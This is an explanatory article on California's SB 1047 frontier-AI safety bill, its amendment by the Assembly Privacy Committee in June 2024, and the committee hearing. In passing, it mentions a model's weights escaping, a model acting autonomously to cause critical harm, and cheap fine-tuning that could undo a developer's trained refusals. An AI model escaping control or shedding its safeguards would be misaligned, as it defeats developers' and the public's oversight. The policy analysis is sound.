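# SB 1047 before the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, June 2024

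## The bill that reached the committee in June 2024

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the companies that train the largest AI models. Its author was State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco. The state Senate passed the bill in May and sent it to the Assembly, where the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, rewrote much of it and passed it 8–0 on 18 June. The Assembly Judiciary Committee passed it 9–1 on 2 July and sent it to the Appropriations Committee. The bill cleared both houses by the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

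The Privacy Committee voted on the bill in June, and the Judiciary Committee voted in July to send it on to Appropriations. Accounts of the bill sometimes merge the two hearings and put the Privacy Committee's vote in July. This mistake is easy to make because some summaries omit the June hearing. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), for example, went straight from the Senate vote in May to the Judiciary vote in July. Each committee made its own amendments, so working out who changed what requires keeping the hearings separate.

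### How a bill moves through the second house

A California bill has to pass both houses in the same form. Once the Senate has passed a Senate bill, the Assembly more or less starts over, with a formal first reading and then referral to a policy committee, which judges the bill on its merits. A bill that touches two committees' fields can go to both in turn, an arrangement called double referral. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a dated log of the bill's progress, has the double referral of SB 1047 on 3 June: Privacy, then Judiciary. (The Senate had done the same in February, with its Judiciary and Governmental Organization committees.)

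Before each hearing, the committee's staff publish an analysis that explains the bill, proposes amendments and lists supporters and opponents. The author can also amend the bill before the hearing, as Wiener did on 5 June. The author and the committee usually negotiate and agree on the committee's amendments, because the author wants its members' votes. Members then vote "do pass as amended", which approves the bill with the agreed changes.

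The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection voted on 18 June, but the new text did not appear until 20 June, so the bill in print on the day of the hearing was still the 5 June version. The committee's staff analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), instead summarizes the bill "as proposed to be amended". Its summary differs from the bill Wiener brought to the committee on several provisions, including the definition of a covered model and whether there is an exemption.

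A bill that would cost the state money must also pass the Appropriations Committee, which reviews its cost. Appropriations committees can put expensive bills on a "suspense file" and decide on them later as a group. The Senate's committee held SB 1047 there for ten days in May. The full Assembly then votes, and if the Assembly has changed the bill, the Senate must agree to the changes before it goes to the governor.

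### From SB 294 to the 5 June text

In September 2023, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 294, an "intent bill", which states what the Legislature means to do later but lacks full legal text. Such a bill could not move through the normal process at that point in the year. Wiener's office explained in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* that its purpose was to draw comment. SB 294 outlined most of what became SB 1047: safety testing and disclosure for models above some level of computing power, liability for developers who fail to take precautions, identity checks on customers of large cloud services, and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. It reached the Senate Rules Committee before it was withdrawn, according to Industry Insider, a trade news site on government technology.

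The full bill followed on 7 February 2024 as SB 1047. In his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, Senator Scott Wiener argued for it on the grounds that Congress was paralyzed, President Biden's executive order on AI had a doubtful future, and California was home to the industry. He described the bill's duties as basic precautions that responsible developers had already begun to take voluntarily.

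The bill had three sponsors, which in Sacramento are outside groups that back a bill and help develop it, not the legislator who authors it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that published a one-sentence statement in 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of several leading laboratories signed it. Encode Justice is a youth organization founded by Sneha Revanur. Economic Security California Action had a different concern, the concentration of the AI market in a few companies. Its announcement, *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024), presented CalCompute before the safety rules.

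The bill passed the Senate committees on Judiciary 9–0, Governmental Organization 11–0 and Appropriations 5–0, and the full Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May.

The bill's text changed repeatedly before it reached the committee, mostly in developers' favor. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes the March 2024 version, which required a developer to establish before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had, or might come close to having, a dangerous capability. The March version also covered models of any size that could be expected to perform about as well as the largest ones.

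Wiener renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" during the Senate stage, and on 5 June he loosened several terms. MultiState, in *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, traces the main changes to complaints from industry groups. Critics had feared that many models would soon pass the size threshold and that the "similar performance" clause would eventually cover small ones too, so Wiener deleted the clause and added a minimum training cost of $100 million. He replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance". He also limited developers' responsibility for other people's modifications of their models and narrowed the shutdown duty to help open-source developers. Some supporters of regulation thought the minimum cost conceded too much because it confined the bill to the largest and best-financed models.

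### Which models the bill covered

Training an AI model means repeatedly running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute. Training compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do, but it is convenient for lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test.

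The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in the 5 June version, set the training threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are calculations on whole numbers or on numbers with a decimal point. To count as a "computing cluster" under the bill, a set of linked machines needed a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, the smallest such cluster would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum, so they would take longer.

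Biden's executive order used the same figure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models in June 2024 had used roughly a tenth of it, so the bill was aimed at models that nobody had yet released.

A covered model's training compute also had to be worth more than $100 million at average cloud prices, as the developer reasonably assessed them at the time of training. This threshold matches the one of 10^26 operations when a dollar buys 10^18 operations. If computing became cheaper than that, a model trained with just over 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million, and the bill would not cover it. Falling prices would therefore have raised the amount of compute needed for coverage year by year, as would indexing the $100 million to inflation from 2026.

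Most developers who work with AI take an existing model and fine-tune it, which means adjusting its weights by training it further on new data. The 5 June text used the term "derivative model" (later "covered model derivative" in the committee's wording) for a copy of a model, modified or not, and for a model combined with other software. Most duties fell on the developer of the original model. But if someone fine-tuned a model with more than 25 percent of the compute used to train the original, the result no longer counted as a derivative. For an original trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. Below that threshold, the original developer still had to guard against what others might do with the modified model.

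The harms that the bill aimed to prevent, its "critical harms", were these:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones;
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously, where a human doing the same with the necessary mental state would break the Penal Code, and where the conduct injured someone or stole or harmed property;
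- other grave threats to public safety of comparable severity.

A model had a "hazardous capability" if someone could use it to enable one of these harms in a way that would be significantly more difficult without such a model. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned or modified the model to bring it out.

### The exemption and the duties

The bill's other requirements depended on whether a covered model had a limited duty exemption. A developer could determine before training began that a model qualified, if the developer could provide reasonable assurance that the model did not have, and would not come close to having, a hazardous capability. The determination had to include a safety margin and account for later modifications. The bill's definition of "reasonable assurance" did not require full or practical certainty. The developer then certified the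 basis for its determination, under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division, a new office in the state's Department of Technology.

A developer could qualify more easily if its model would do worse on the relevant benchmarks, and be no more capable in general, than another model that already had an exemption or a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a LessWrong post about an earlier version of the bill, explains that only developers training the most powerful models would have to argue for an exemption from scratch, because other developers could point to a model already cleared. The text identified the relevant benchmarks by reference to the definition of a covered model, but Wiener's amendments had just removed every mention of benchmarks from that definition.

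A developer who claimed the exemption in good faith but was wrong was protected if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied with the other duties. An unreasonable claim gave no protection, and a claim was unreasonable if the developer had overlooked a risk, or a weakness in its testing, that another developer of a comparable model or a recognized standards body had already identified by the time of release. The committee would remove the exemption partly because it required developers to judge a model that did not yet exist.

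Before training could start, a developer without an exemption had to secure the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers. It also had to follow industry best practice and guidance from the Frontier Model Division and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Finally, it had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, which meant stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every machine in the custody or control of the developer or a computing cluster's operator. The 5 June text excepted models to which others had access under a license that the licensor neither granted case by case nor negotiated separately. This in effect described a standard open-source license, but open-source developers remained unhappy with the exception.

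The bill's central document was the safety and security protocol, in which the developer had to give reasonable assurance either that it would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm from such a model. The protocol had to specify tests and passing results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and set out the conditions that would trigger a full shutdown. The developer had to send a copy to the Frontier Model Division, put senior staff in charge of carrying out the protocol, and review it every year. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not begin training.

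After training, the developer tested the finished model to see whether it qualified for the exemption after all. If it did not, the developer had further duties before release. It had to put reasonable safeguards in place to prevent anyone from using the model, or a derivative of it, to cause a critical harm. It also had to make the model's actions traceable to the model and its user as far as reasonably possible, and to pass suitable requirements on to those who built derivatives. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. Each year, the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to certify compliance, again under penalty of perjury.

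### Reporting, customer checks and enforcement

The bill gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Frontier Model Division. Incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of the controls around it, unauthorized use of a hazardous capability, and behavior that no user had requested and materially raised the risk of such use. The Division was to anonymize and publish the reports.

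Under the bill, when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator of the computing cluster had to record who the customer was, how the customer paid and what the computing was for, and to assess whether the customer meant to deploy a covered model. The operator had to keep the records for seven years and be able to shut the model down in an emergency. Both cluster operators and developers selling access to covered models had to publish uniform prices.

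The bill directed the Department of Technology to hire consultants to create CalCompute, a computing cluster for research into the safe deployment of AI and for widening access to computing. Economic Security California Action cared about this section most, but it was less certain to take effect than the rest of the bill because it depended on funding from a later state budget.

SB 1047 protected employees who told the Attorney General that their company was breaking the safety rules. It defined "employee" broadly, to include contractors, unpaid advisers who assessed hazardous capabilities, and corporate officers. It also required companies to run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and to send monthly updates to the person who raised them.

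The Attorney General could sue for damages and ask a court to halt a violation. The court could even order the deletion of a model and its weights, but it could grant such injunctions only after death, injury, theft or harm to property, or where there was an imminent threat to public safety. Civil penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the $100 million threshold. (The Privacy Committee's summary gives the older formula, a share of the whole development cost excluding labor, which would have allowed larger fines.) Courts could not impose these penalties or order a model's deletion for violations before 1 January 2026, or award damages for violations before 1 July 2025.

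## The committee's analysis and amendments

Slater Sharp and Josh Tosney, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, prepared the committee's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), for the 18 June hearing. The Senate Judiciary Committee had already covered the general background, so Sharp and Tosney concentrated on problems in the 5 June text and how the amendments would fix them. They accepted the bill's purpose. They began by quoting an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of risks as grave as human extinction, and they called the amended bill "a strong framework for effective oversight".

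Some amendments tightened the bill, some loosened it, and several did both. Staff did not group them this way, and they did not discuss a few changes that mattered a lot to developers.

### Amendments that tightened the bill

The largest change removed the limited duty exemption, which developers could claim before training a model. Staff quoted an objection from the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill on behalf of a coalition of trade associations. The Chamber argued that developers had to train a model to test it, but could not train it until they had determined that it qualified for the exemption. It wrote that this "perpetual catch-22" would prevent developers from training frontier models. Staff agreed that asking developers to assess a model before it existed was confusing. They also reasoned that because the bill treated models above a certain size as inherently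 risky, it made little sense to exempt some of them completely.

The Chamber overstated its case. Under the California Legislature's 5 June text, a developer "may determine" that a model qualifies for the exemption. A developer that could not determine this could still train the model if it took on the security, shutdown and protocol duties, then claim the exemption after testing the finished model. A developer whose model was less capable than others already cleared only had to point that out.

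The duties themselves posed a difficulty. A developer without an exemption could not start training a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, and its safety and security protocol had to give reasonable assurance about the model before it was trained.

The amendments removed much of this difficulty. Developers no longer had to certify anything about an untrained model under penalty of perjury. The committee also replaced the ban on starting training if there was an unreasonable risk with a requirement to take "other reasonable measures" against such risks. Staff did not mention the ban's deletion in their explanation. Developers would now assess the model itself after training and before using or releasing it. Before training, they still needed a protocol that provided reasonable assurance that following it would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical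 harm. The protocol also had to identify the tests and results that would be sufficient to show this.

A developer could probably give this assurance more easily than it could have claimed the exemption, because the assurance concerned a plan. It could promise to stop training if a test went badly, or to add safeguards before release, without knowing what the model would be able to do. But if nobody knows which tests would reveal a dangerous ability in a model ten times the size of any existing one, the developer cannot be sure in advance that its tests are sufficient. The amendments did not solve that problem, and they created a smaller one. Read literally, the amended bill required developers to assess a model before "using" it, with no exception for the use that testing requires. The enrolled bill, the final version that both houses passed, added that exception.

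The Chamber had complained that developers could not claim the exemption. The committee responded by abolishing it, so developers now had the full set of duties for every covered model, however harmless.

The committee also rewrote the definition of a developer. The 5 June text had defined one as a person who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" an AI model, with exceptions that included one for a computing cluster. Staff asked whether OpenAI would stop being a developer if it bought a cluster and used it only to train its next model. That reading seems strained, since buying a cluster does not turn a company into one, but the exceptions were confusing. Under the new definition, a developer was whoever performed the initial training of a covered model, or fine-tuned one with enough computing power to create a new covered model. This was much clearer, but it left out ownership,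 so a company that bought a finished model outright would apparently have had none of a developer's duties.

Staff found another loophole in the rules on derivatives. Most duties applied only to nonderivative models, and a "derivative model" could be an unmodified copy. A developer could train a model, copy it unchanged onto other hardware and argue that the copy was exempt. The committee closed the loophole by applying the duties to "covered models and covered model derivatives" and making the original developer responsible for both. This was sensible for a company running its own copies, but some duties, such as the duty to put safeguards in place, also extended to derivatives that other people controlled.

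The amendments made the ban on releasing dangerous models more explicit. The 5 June text had required developers to "refrain" from commercial, public or widespread use of a covered model if an unreasonable risk remained. Staff cited Merriam-Webster's definition of the word, which mentions resisting a passing impulse, and concluded that the bill arguably required developers only to try their best not to release such a model. A court might well have read "shall refrain" as a ban anyway, but the new wording, "shall not", removed the doubt. The bill still did not define "unreasonable risk", so developers would have had to guess what a court would consider unreasonable.

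The committee also made outside audits compulsory. The 5 June text directed the Frontier Model Division to set up an accreditation process for auditors but did not require developers to use an accredited one. The amendments required developers, from 1 January 2028, to get a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model or a derivative. This would have given auditors something close to a veto over releases. The old compute thresholds stayed in force if the Division was late in setting new ones, but there was no similar fallback if it was late in accrediting auditors.

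### Amendments that loosened the bill

The full shutdown requirement worried open-source developers almost from the start, because a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot switch off copies that others have downloaded. The 5 June text did not cover copies on other people's own machines, but it did cover copies on a computing cluster unless its clause about licenses excepted them. Committee staff again quoted the Chamber, which wrote that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses they could not control, making it harder to release models openly. The Chamber called the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and insufficient, and argued that liability should rest with the user who meant to do harm.

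The committee redefined a full shutdown as stopping a covered model's training, the covered model itself, or the derivatives that its developer controlled. An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so the developer's shutdown duty no longer covered a copy that someone else controlled, even if it ran on a computing cluster. Staff added that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model instead of the model itself, and that the open-source community could "rest easy" about kill switches. The amended definition required developer control only for derivatives, not for "a covered model", but the enrolled text extended that requirement to covered models.

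This addressed only part of the Chamber's complaint. Developers would not have to be able to shut down copies held by others, but they would still need reasonable safeguards to prevent derivatives from causing critical harm, and they could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would cause it. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer would therefore still have to consider what anyone might do with them.

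The amendments also relaxed developers' duty to follow guidance, a change that staff did not separately explain. The 5 June text required developers to "implement all covered guidance", including industry best practice. The Division could in effect have made binding rules just by publishing guidance, and a common practice among competitors could have become a legal duty. The amended bill required developers only to "consider" applicable guidance from the Division, NIST and other reputable standards bodies. Auditors would certify compliance with the bill itself and no longer with the Division's own standards. It was unclear what "considering" guidance involved, or whether a developer that rejected some of it had to explain why.

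The amendments also narrowed the reporting duty. Under the 5 June text, a developer without an exemption had to report any theft of a covered model's weights. The amended text required a report only if an incident "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm.

### Critical harm and public information

The 5 June text used both "hazardous capability" and "critical harm" to describe the danger. The committee rewrote the bill to refer to the risk that a model or its derivatives would cause or enable a critical harm.

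This change, which staff presented as a simplification, also altered what developers had to show. Safeguards can reduce the risk a model poses without changing its capabilities. The old protocol rules had let developers rely on safeguards as an alternative to showing that a model lacked hazardous capabilities, and now safeguards could count throughout. The committee also dropped the required safety margin and the rule that a capability counted even if only outside experts could bring it out, although protocols still had to assess the risks of later modifications. The testing rules still mentioned "hazardous capabilities" once, without a definition, and the mention remained in the California Legislature's 3 July text.

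The amendments widened the list of harms in one way and narrowed it in another. Mass casualties from a cyberattack, or from a model acting autonomously, now counted even without $500 million of damage. But a model's autonomous conduct now counted only if it would be a serious or violent felony if committed by a human. Before, any violation of the Penal Code was enough if it caused the required damage and involved either injury to a person or theft of or harm to property.

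The definition of a hazardous capability had also been limited to harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. Staff thought this excluded too much. Their example was an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, which the bill might not cover because the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife. (A stabbing spree would be very unlikely to do $500 million of damage, but the same reasoning could apply to a larger attack.) Wiener and the sponsors explained that they had meant to exclude information that people could easily find elsewhere, such as online. The new exclusion therefore applied only to harms from information that a model outputs "if the information is otherwise publicly accessible".

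Staff admitted that this solution was imperfect. It effectively gave advanced AI some of the protections that websites have under Section 230, the federal law that shields them from liability for what their users post. It also did not address information that was online only because another advanced model had produced it.

The amendment strengthened the bill against harms that a model causes on its own but weakened it against some harms that a model helps people cause. Staff did not raise this further problem. Suppose public papers describe every step in making a weapon, and a model finds the papers, puts the steps in order and corrects the mistakes. Under the old test, the question was whether the weapon would have been much harder to make without the model, and it might well have been. Under the new test, the developer could argue that all the information was already public.

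### Adjustable thresholds and a fixed price

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was also concerned that the compute thresholds would go out of date. Staff thought it possible but unlikely that OpenAI's GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. Better training data and model designs might make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous, and the European Union already used that figure as a threshold. Alternatively, models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless, in which case the Division would waste time on them while models ten or a thousand times larger were in use.

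The committee responded by letting the Division update the thresholds by regulation every year from 2027. The updates had to reflect technological developments, the scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and apply to the models that posed the greatest risk. The Division also had to consider federal thresholds and hear from academics, industry, government and the open-source community. It could not change the $100 million minimum cost.

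Because the $100 million minimum cost was fixed, the Division could raise the computing threshold for new models, but lowering it would have little effect. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million. A model trained with 10^25 operations would cost about $10 million, so the bill would not cover it even if the Division lowered the threshold to 10^25. The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, expected falling prices to start excluding even models above 10^26 operations in 2024, and cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that 10^26 operations cost $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100 chips. At $70 million, a developer could use about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before reaching the minimum cost. Staff acknowledged that the Legislature might have to change the minimum if cheaper models proved dangerous.

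The committee also changed the threshold at which a fine-tuned model became a new model, from 25 percent of the original's training compute to a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. That is 30 percent of the compute for a model trained with 10^26 operations, but only 3 percent for one trained with 10^27. Anyone who reached the threshold became the developer of a new covered model. Otherwise, the original developer remained responsible for the fine-tuned model.

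### How little fine-tuning changes a model

Staff doubted that the original developer could bear this responsibility, and used GPT-4 as an example. OpenAI had reportedly trained it on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), though staff warned that the leaked specifications behind this figure might not be entirely reliable. According to OpenAI's fine-tuning guide, a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 examples. At about 2,048 tokens each, 100 examples total roughly 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of the training data.

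This can be compared with the bill's threshold using a hypothetical model trained on 13 trillion tokens with 10^26 operations. The comparison assumes that fine-tuning takes about as much computing per token as the original training, and that a dollar buys 10^18 operations.

| | Tokens | Operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 13 trillion | 10^26 | $100 million |
| Threshold for a new covered model | 3.9 trillion | 3 × 10^25 | $30 million |
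| Behavior begins to change | 200,000 | 1.5 × 10^18 | $1.50 |

The threshold is nearly 20 million times the amount of fine-tuning at which behavior begins to change. Training on the examples several times would narrow the gap, but not by much on this scale.

However, a model can start giving shorter answers or using a different format without gaining a dangerous capability. To help someone build a biological weapon, it must contain the relevant information, and 100 examples are unlikely to supply much of that if the original training did not. They might be enough, though, to make a model reveal information it already contains but that its developer trained it to withhold. The example gives good reason to doubt that the original developer could guarantee a model's safety all the way up to the threshold, but it does not show where between 200,000 and 3.9 trillion tokens the danger begins.

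Lowering the fine-tuning threshold would not obviously help either. If the Division set it near the bottom of that range, a student who spent two dollars fine-tuning a covered model would become a developer and would have to write a protocol and, from 2028, pay an auditor. The threshold had no minimum cost until amendments in August set one of $10 million. The committee kept the threshold at 3 × 10^25 operations until 2027 and left the Division to decide, as evidence came in, what it should be after that.

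### The Board of Frontier Models

The Division would have power over the thresholds and the accreditation of auditors, so it would help decide whom the bill covered and how strictly to enforce it. To keep the Division accountable, the committee moved it from the Department of Technology to the Government Operations Agency and put it under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would appoint one member each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, subject to Senate confirmation. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint one each.

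Staff hoped the mixture would keep the Division's work "fair and free of bias". The amendments reserved no seat for a specialist in AI safety or a representative of the public, although the two legislative appointees could have been either. They also set no terms of office or voting rules for the board.

### The staff's verdict and the author's commitments

Committee staff thought there were many misconceptions about the bill and said its requirements "are not onerous". They gave three reasons: the bill affected only models that cost over $100 million to train, its risk assessments broadly matched existing guidelines and what developers already claimed to do, and its shutdown requirement applied only to models that developers controlled.

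The claim about cost was not quite right, because someone could create a covered model by fine-tuning an existing one for about $30 million. Staff did not estimate what the risk assessments would cost. They also denied that the bill created a state-sponsored licensing regime. This was formally true, since no state office would approve individual models, but from 2028 a developer would need a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing one, which is fairly close to licensing.

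Staff did not regard the bill as finished, and wrote that "the devil will be in the details". Wiener made six commitments to further work:

- to restructure the enforcement provisions with the Assembly Judiciary Committee;
- to expand the whistleblower protections, also with that committee;
- to place CalCompute in California's university system instead of the Department of Technology;
- to flesh out the structure and responsibilities of the Board of Frontier Models;
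- to work out a narrow exemption from "critical harm" for information that models produce;
- to clarify the bill's language and bring its terms into line with industry standards, without changing its overall effect.

The Privacy Committee's amendments left the penalties and the Attorney General's power to sue largely unchanged. Those were matters for the Judiciary Committee, which would hear the bill next.

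## The hearing and vote of 18 June 2024

The Privacy Committee met at 1:30 p.m. on a Tuesday in Room 126 of the State Capitol. SB 1047 was fourth on the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Agenda* (2024), but Wiener was the first senator to arrive, so Bauer-Kahan took his bill first. She allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes per witness. According to the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), most of the substantive argument came afterwards, when members asked questions.

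### The case for the bill

Wiener began by accepting the committee's amendments. He said the bill covered only very large models that, as far as he knew, did not exist yet. Developers would have to look for a concrete risk of catastrophe and reduce it, but they would not have to eliminate it or get the government's permission to release a model.

Wiener argued that AI companies had already agreed to evaluate their most powerful models for safety. They had promised this publicly at a summit in Seoul a few weeks earlier, so he did not see how anyone could call such evaluations impossible. He still wanted a law because nobody knew who would run these companies in five years, or how much pressure they would face to make a profit.

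His two witnesses were from the bill's sponsors. Sneha Revanur, the 19-year-old founder of Encode Justice, said companies were racing to release stronger models and the public had no say. Ari Kagan of Economic Security California Action had founded a startup that used AI to help nonprofits build donation software. He said the bill dealt with a narrow set of risks, such as another pandemic or the loss of the state's electric grid, which current models did not pose but the next generation might. He named Google, Meta and OpenAI among the companies that had made voluntary promises in Seoul, and argued that a company careful enough to keep such promises falls behind its competitors.

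The Seoul promises are good evidence that companies could test their models, but weaker evidence that they had no reason to object to the bill. The companies had promised there to set their own limits on acceptable risk, and nobody could fine them for setting them badly. Under SB 1047, a court could decide that a risk was unreasonable. Wiener acknowledged the difference later in the hearing, when he said the opponents' basic objection "really boils down to the liability piece".

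### The opponents and the registered positions

The first opposition witness, unnamed in the transcript, spoke for a small San Diego company that forecasts weather for farmers, wineries and conservation groups. The witness admitted the bill would not cover the company's model, but feared that rules for large models would affect the small companies that build on them.

Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce said she was still reading the amendments. She called them the most substantial changes to the bill so far and said they made the list of requirements more straightforward. But in her view they did little to address the Chamber's main concerns: arbitrary thresholds, liability for other people's misuse, severe penalties and requirements that developers could not meet.

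Other groups could state only their name and position. California Life Sciences opposed the bill and was seeking an exemption for its industry. BSA, a software trade group, opposed it "unless amended". A representative of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, joined the line of opponents to say that the group would support the bill if amended, which briefly confused Bauer-Kahan.

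The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the organizations that had registered a position in writing:

| Position | Organizations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 39 | Redwood Research, Elicit, SEIU California |
| Support if amended | 2 | Electronic Frontier Foundation, Oakland Privacy |
| Oppose | 19 | California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Chamber of Progress |
| Oppose unless amended | 2 | BSA, California Life Sciences |

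No frontier laboratory had registered support or opposition in its own name, although the hearing was largely about the conduct of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The supporters included many AI safety groups and small AI companies, and a large service workers' union. Most of the opponents were trade associations, and several, such as the California Land Title Association, had little to do with building AI models.

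Some of the written arguments were out of date. The committee's analysis quoted a complaint from Chamber of Progress, a tech industry association, that the bill gave the largest existing models and their derivatives "special treatment" and would leave fewer new competitors. The quotation came from Todd O'Boyle's letter of 11 March (Chamber of Progress, 2024), which was about a much earlier version of the bill. The committee's amendments answered part of the complaint by also making the original developer responsible for derivatives. But a company that lightly modified someone else's model would still have had far fewer duties than one that trained a covered model from scratch.

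In a letter of 26 March, Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2024) wrote that the group could not support the bill as written and asked Wiener to refocus it on CalCompute. She objected to its vague definitions, to the loss of privacy from collecting cloud customers' details, and to a focus on distant catastrophes that drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. By June, Wiener had removed one of the phrases she had criticized, "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior", but refocusing the bill on CalCompute would have meant giving up most of it.

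### Thresholds and startups

Daylami did not explain at the hearing why she considered the thresholds arbitrary, but she had done so in the coalition's letter of 8 May, published by the software trade association SIIA (2024). She argued in the letter that size was a poor measure of risk, because a small model built for malicious purposes could be more dangerous than a large, responsible one, and that any fixed number would be obsolete within a year. At the hearing she also objected to letting the Frontier Model Division change the number. No compute threshold would have satisfied both objections, since a fixed one would go out of date and one that an agency could change would make planning harder.

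The International Center for Law & Economics (2024) published a coalition letter in June that made a more specific criticism. Its signatories pointed out that a company that trained a model above the cost threshold would be regulated permanently, while a competitor could train an equally capable one six months later, at lower prices, and avoid regulation. If a training run costs $110 million and prices then fall by 10 percent, the same run costs $99 million, and the bill does not cover the second model. This is unfair to the first company and also a safety problem, because if the first model is dangerous, so is the second.

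Wiener replied to concerns about startups by saying that the $100 million minimum had not changed, and he complained of online "scare tactics" about tiny companies. The minimum did protect startups from most of the bill's direct duties, but the weather company was concerned about indirect effects. If a court shut down a large model, every company that had built a product on it would lose that product too. The witness also expected that the company might one day spend $100 million on training, since good forecasts take a lot of computing. A company able to spend that much on one model would no longer be small in Wiener's sense.

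### Waiting, staffing and the cost of testing

Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked the first questions. Opponents had told her the bill was premature, so she asked what harm waiting would do. Wiener answered that legislators had waited on data privacy and social media and were now dealing with the results. Kagan had already said that California should not wait for an AI version of Chernobyl or Three Mile Island.

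These comparisons support acting early, but not any particular rule. Social media's harms built up over years, and lawmakers who watched them could still respond, although late. With an engineered pandemic, the first case might be the catastrophe. But lawmakers who act before they have seen any harm are more likely to regulate the wrong thing.

Irwin liked the idea of a Frontier Model Division but doubted that the state could staff it, because she knew from working in cybersecurity how hard it was to hire people with that kind of expertise. Wiener agreed this was a problem throughout government and said the state would have to pay competitive salaries. He thought the Division's job was manageable, partly because developers would now only have to consider its guidance. Irwin suggested giving it fewer tasks or relying more on NIST's standards. The bill let the Division charge developers fees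 to cover its costs, but it could spend the money only if the Legislature appropriated it.

She then asked what testing for catastrophic risks involved and how long it took. Wiener passed the question to Chris Painter, policy director of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies how to test AI models and had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. Painter said that METR took no position on legislation. He estimated that, for the models of the time, getting early evidence that a model lacked the dangerous capabilities covered by the bill took less than ten weeks. He put the cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars to single-digit millions, depending on the company and its methods.

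On a $100 million training run, tests costing $200,000 would add 0.2 percent to the cost, and tests costing $9 million would add 9 percent. This fits Painter's description of the cost as a single-digit percentage, "conservatively". If the same tests were enough for a $1 billion model, they would add less than 1 percent.

The estimate makes it hard to argue that testing alone would be ruinous, but it did not cover the bill's other costs, such as security against sophisticated attackers, shutdown capabilities, legal advice and, from 2028, accredited auditors. It also assumed that the model would pass. If early tests found a dangerous capability, the developer would have to build safeguards and test those too. The bill was aimed at models trained with about ten times as much computing power as any in use when Painter spoke. More capable models would probably take longer to test, because the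 tasks that still challenged them would take longer to run. For a company in a close race, a delay of several weeks might matter more than the money.

### Leaving the state and waiting for Washington

Irwin also asked the opponents what would happen if the bill slowed AI development. Daylami said that businesses might develop AI in a neighboring state instead. Wiener called this "a little bit of a red herring". He said that coverage under the bill, as under California's privacy law, depended on whether a company did business in California, not on where it built its models.

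The amended definition of a developer supports him, since it did not depend on where training took place. A company that moved its engineers to Nevada would still be covered by the bill unless it also gave up its Californian customers, which few large AI companies would want to do. The Chamber's argument is stronger on jobs and future investment, because a company that dislikes a state's politics may open its next office elsewhere even if the move does not change its legal duties.

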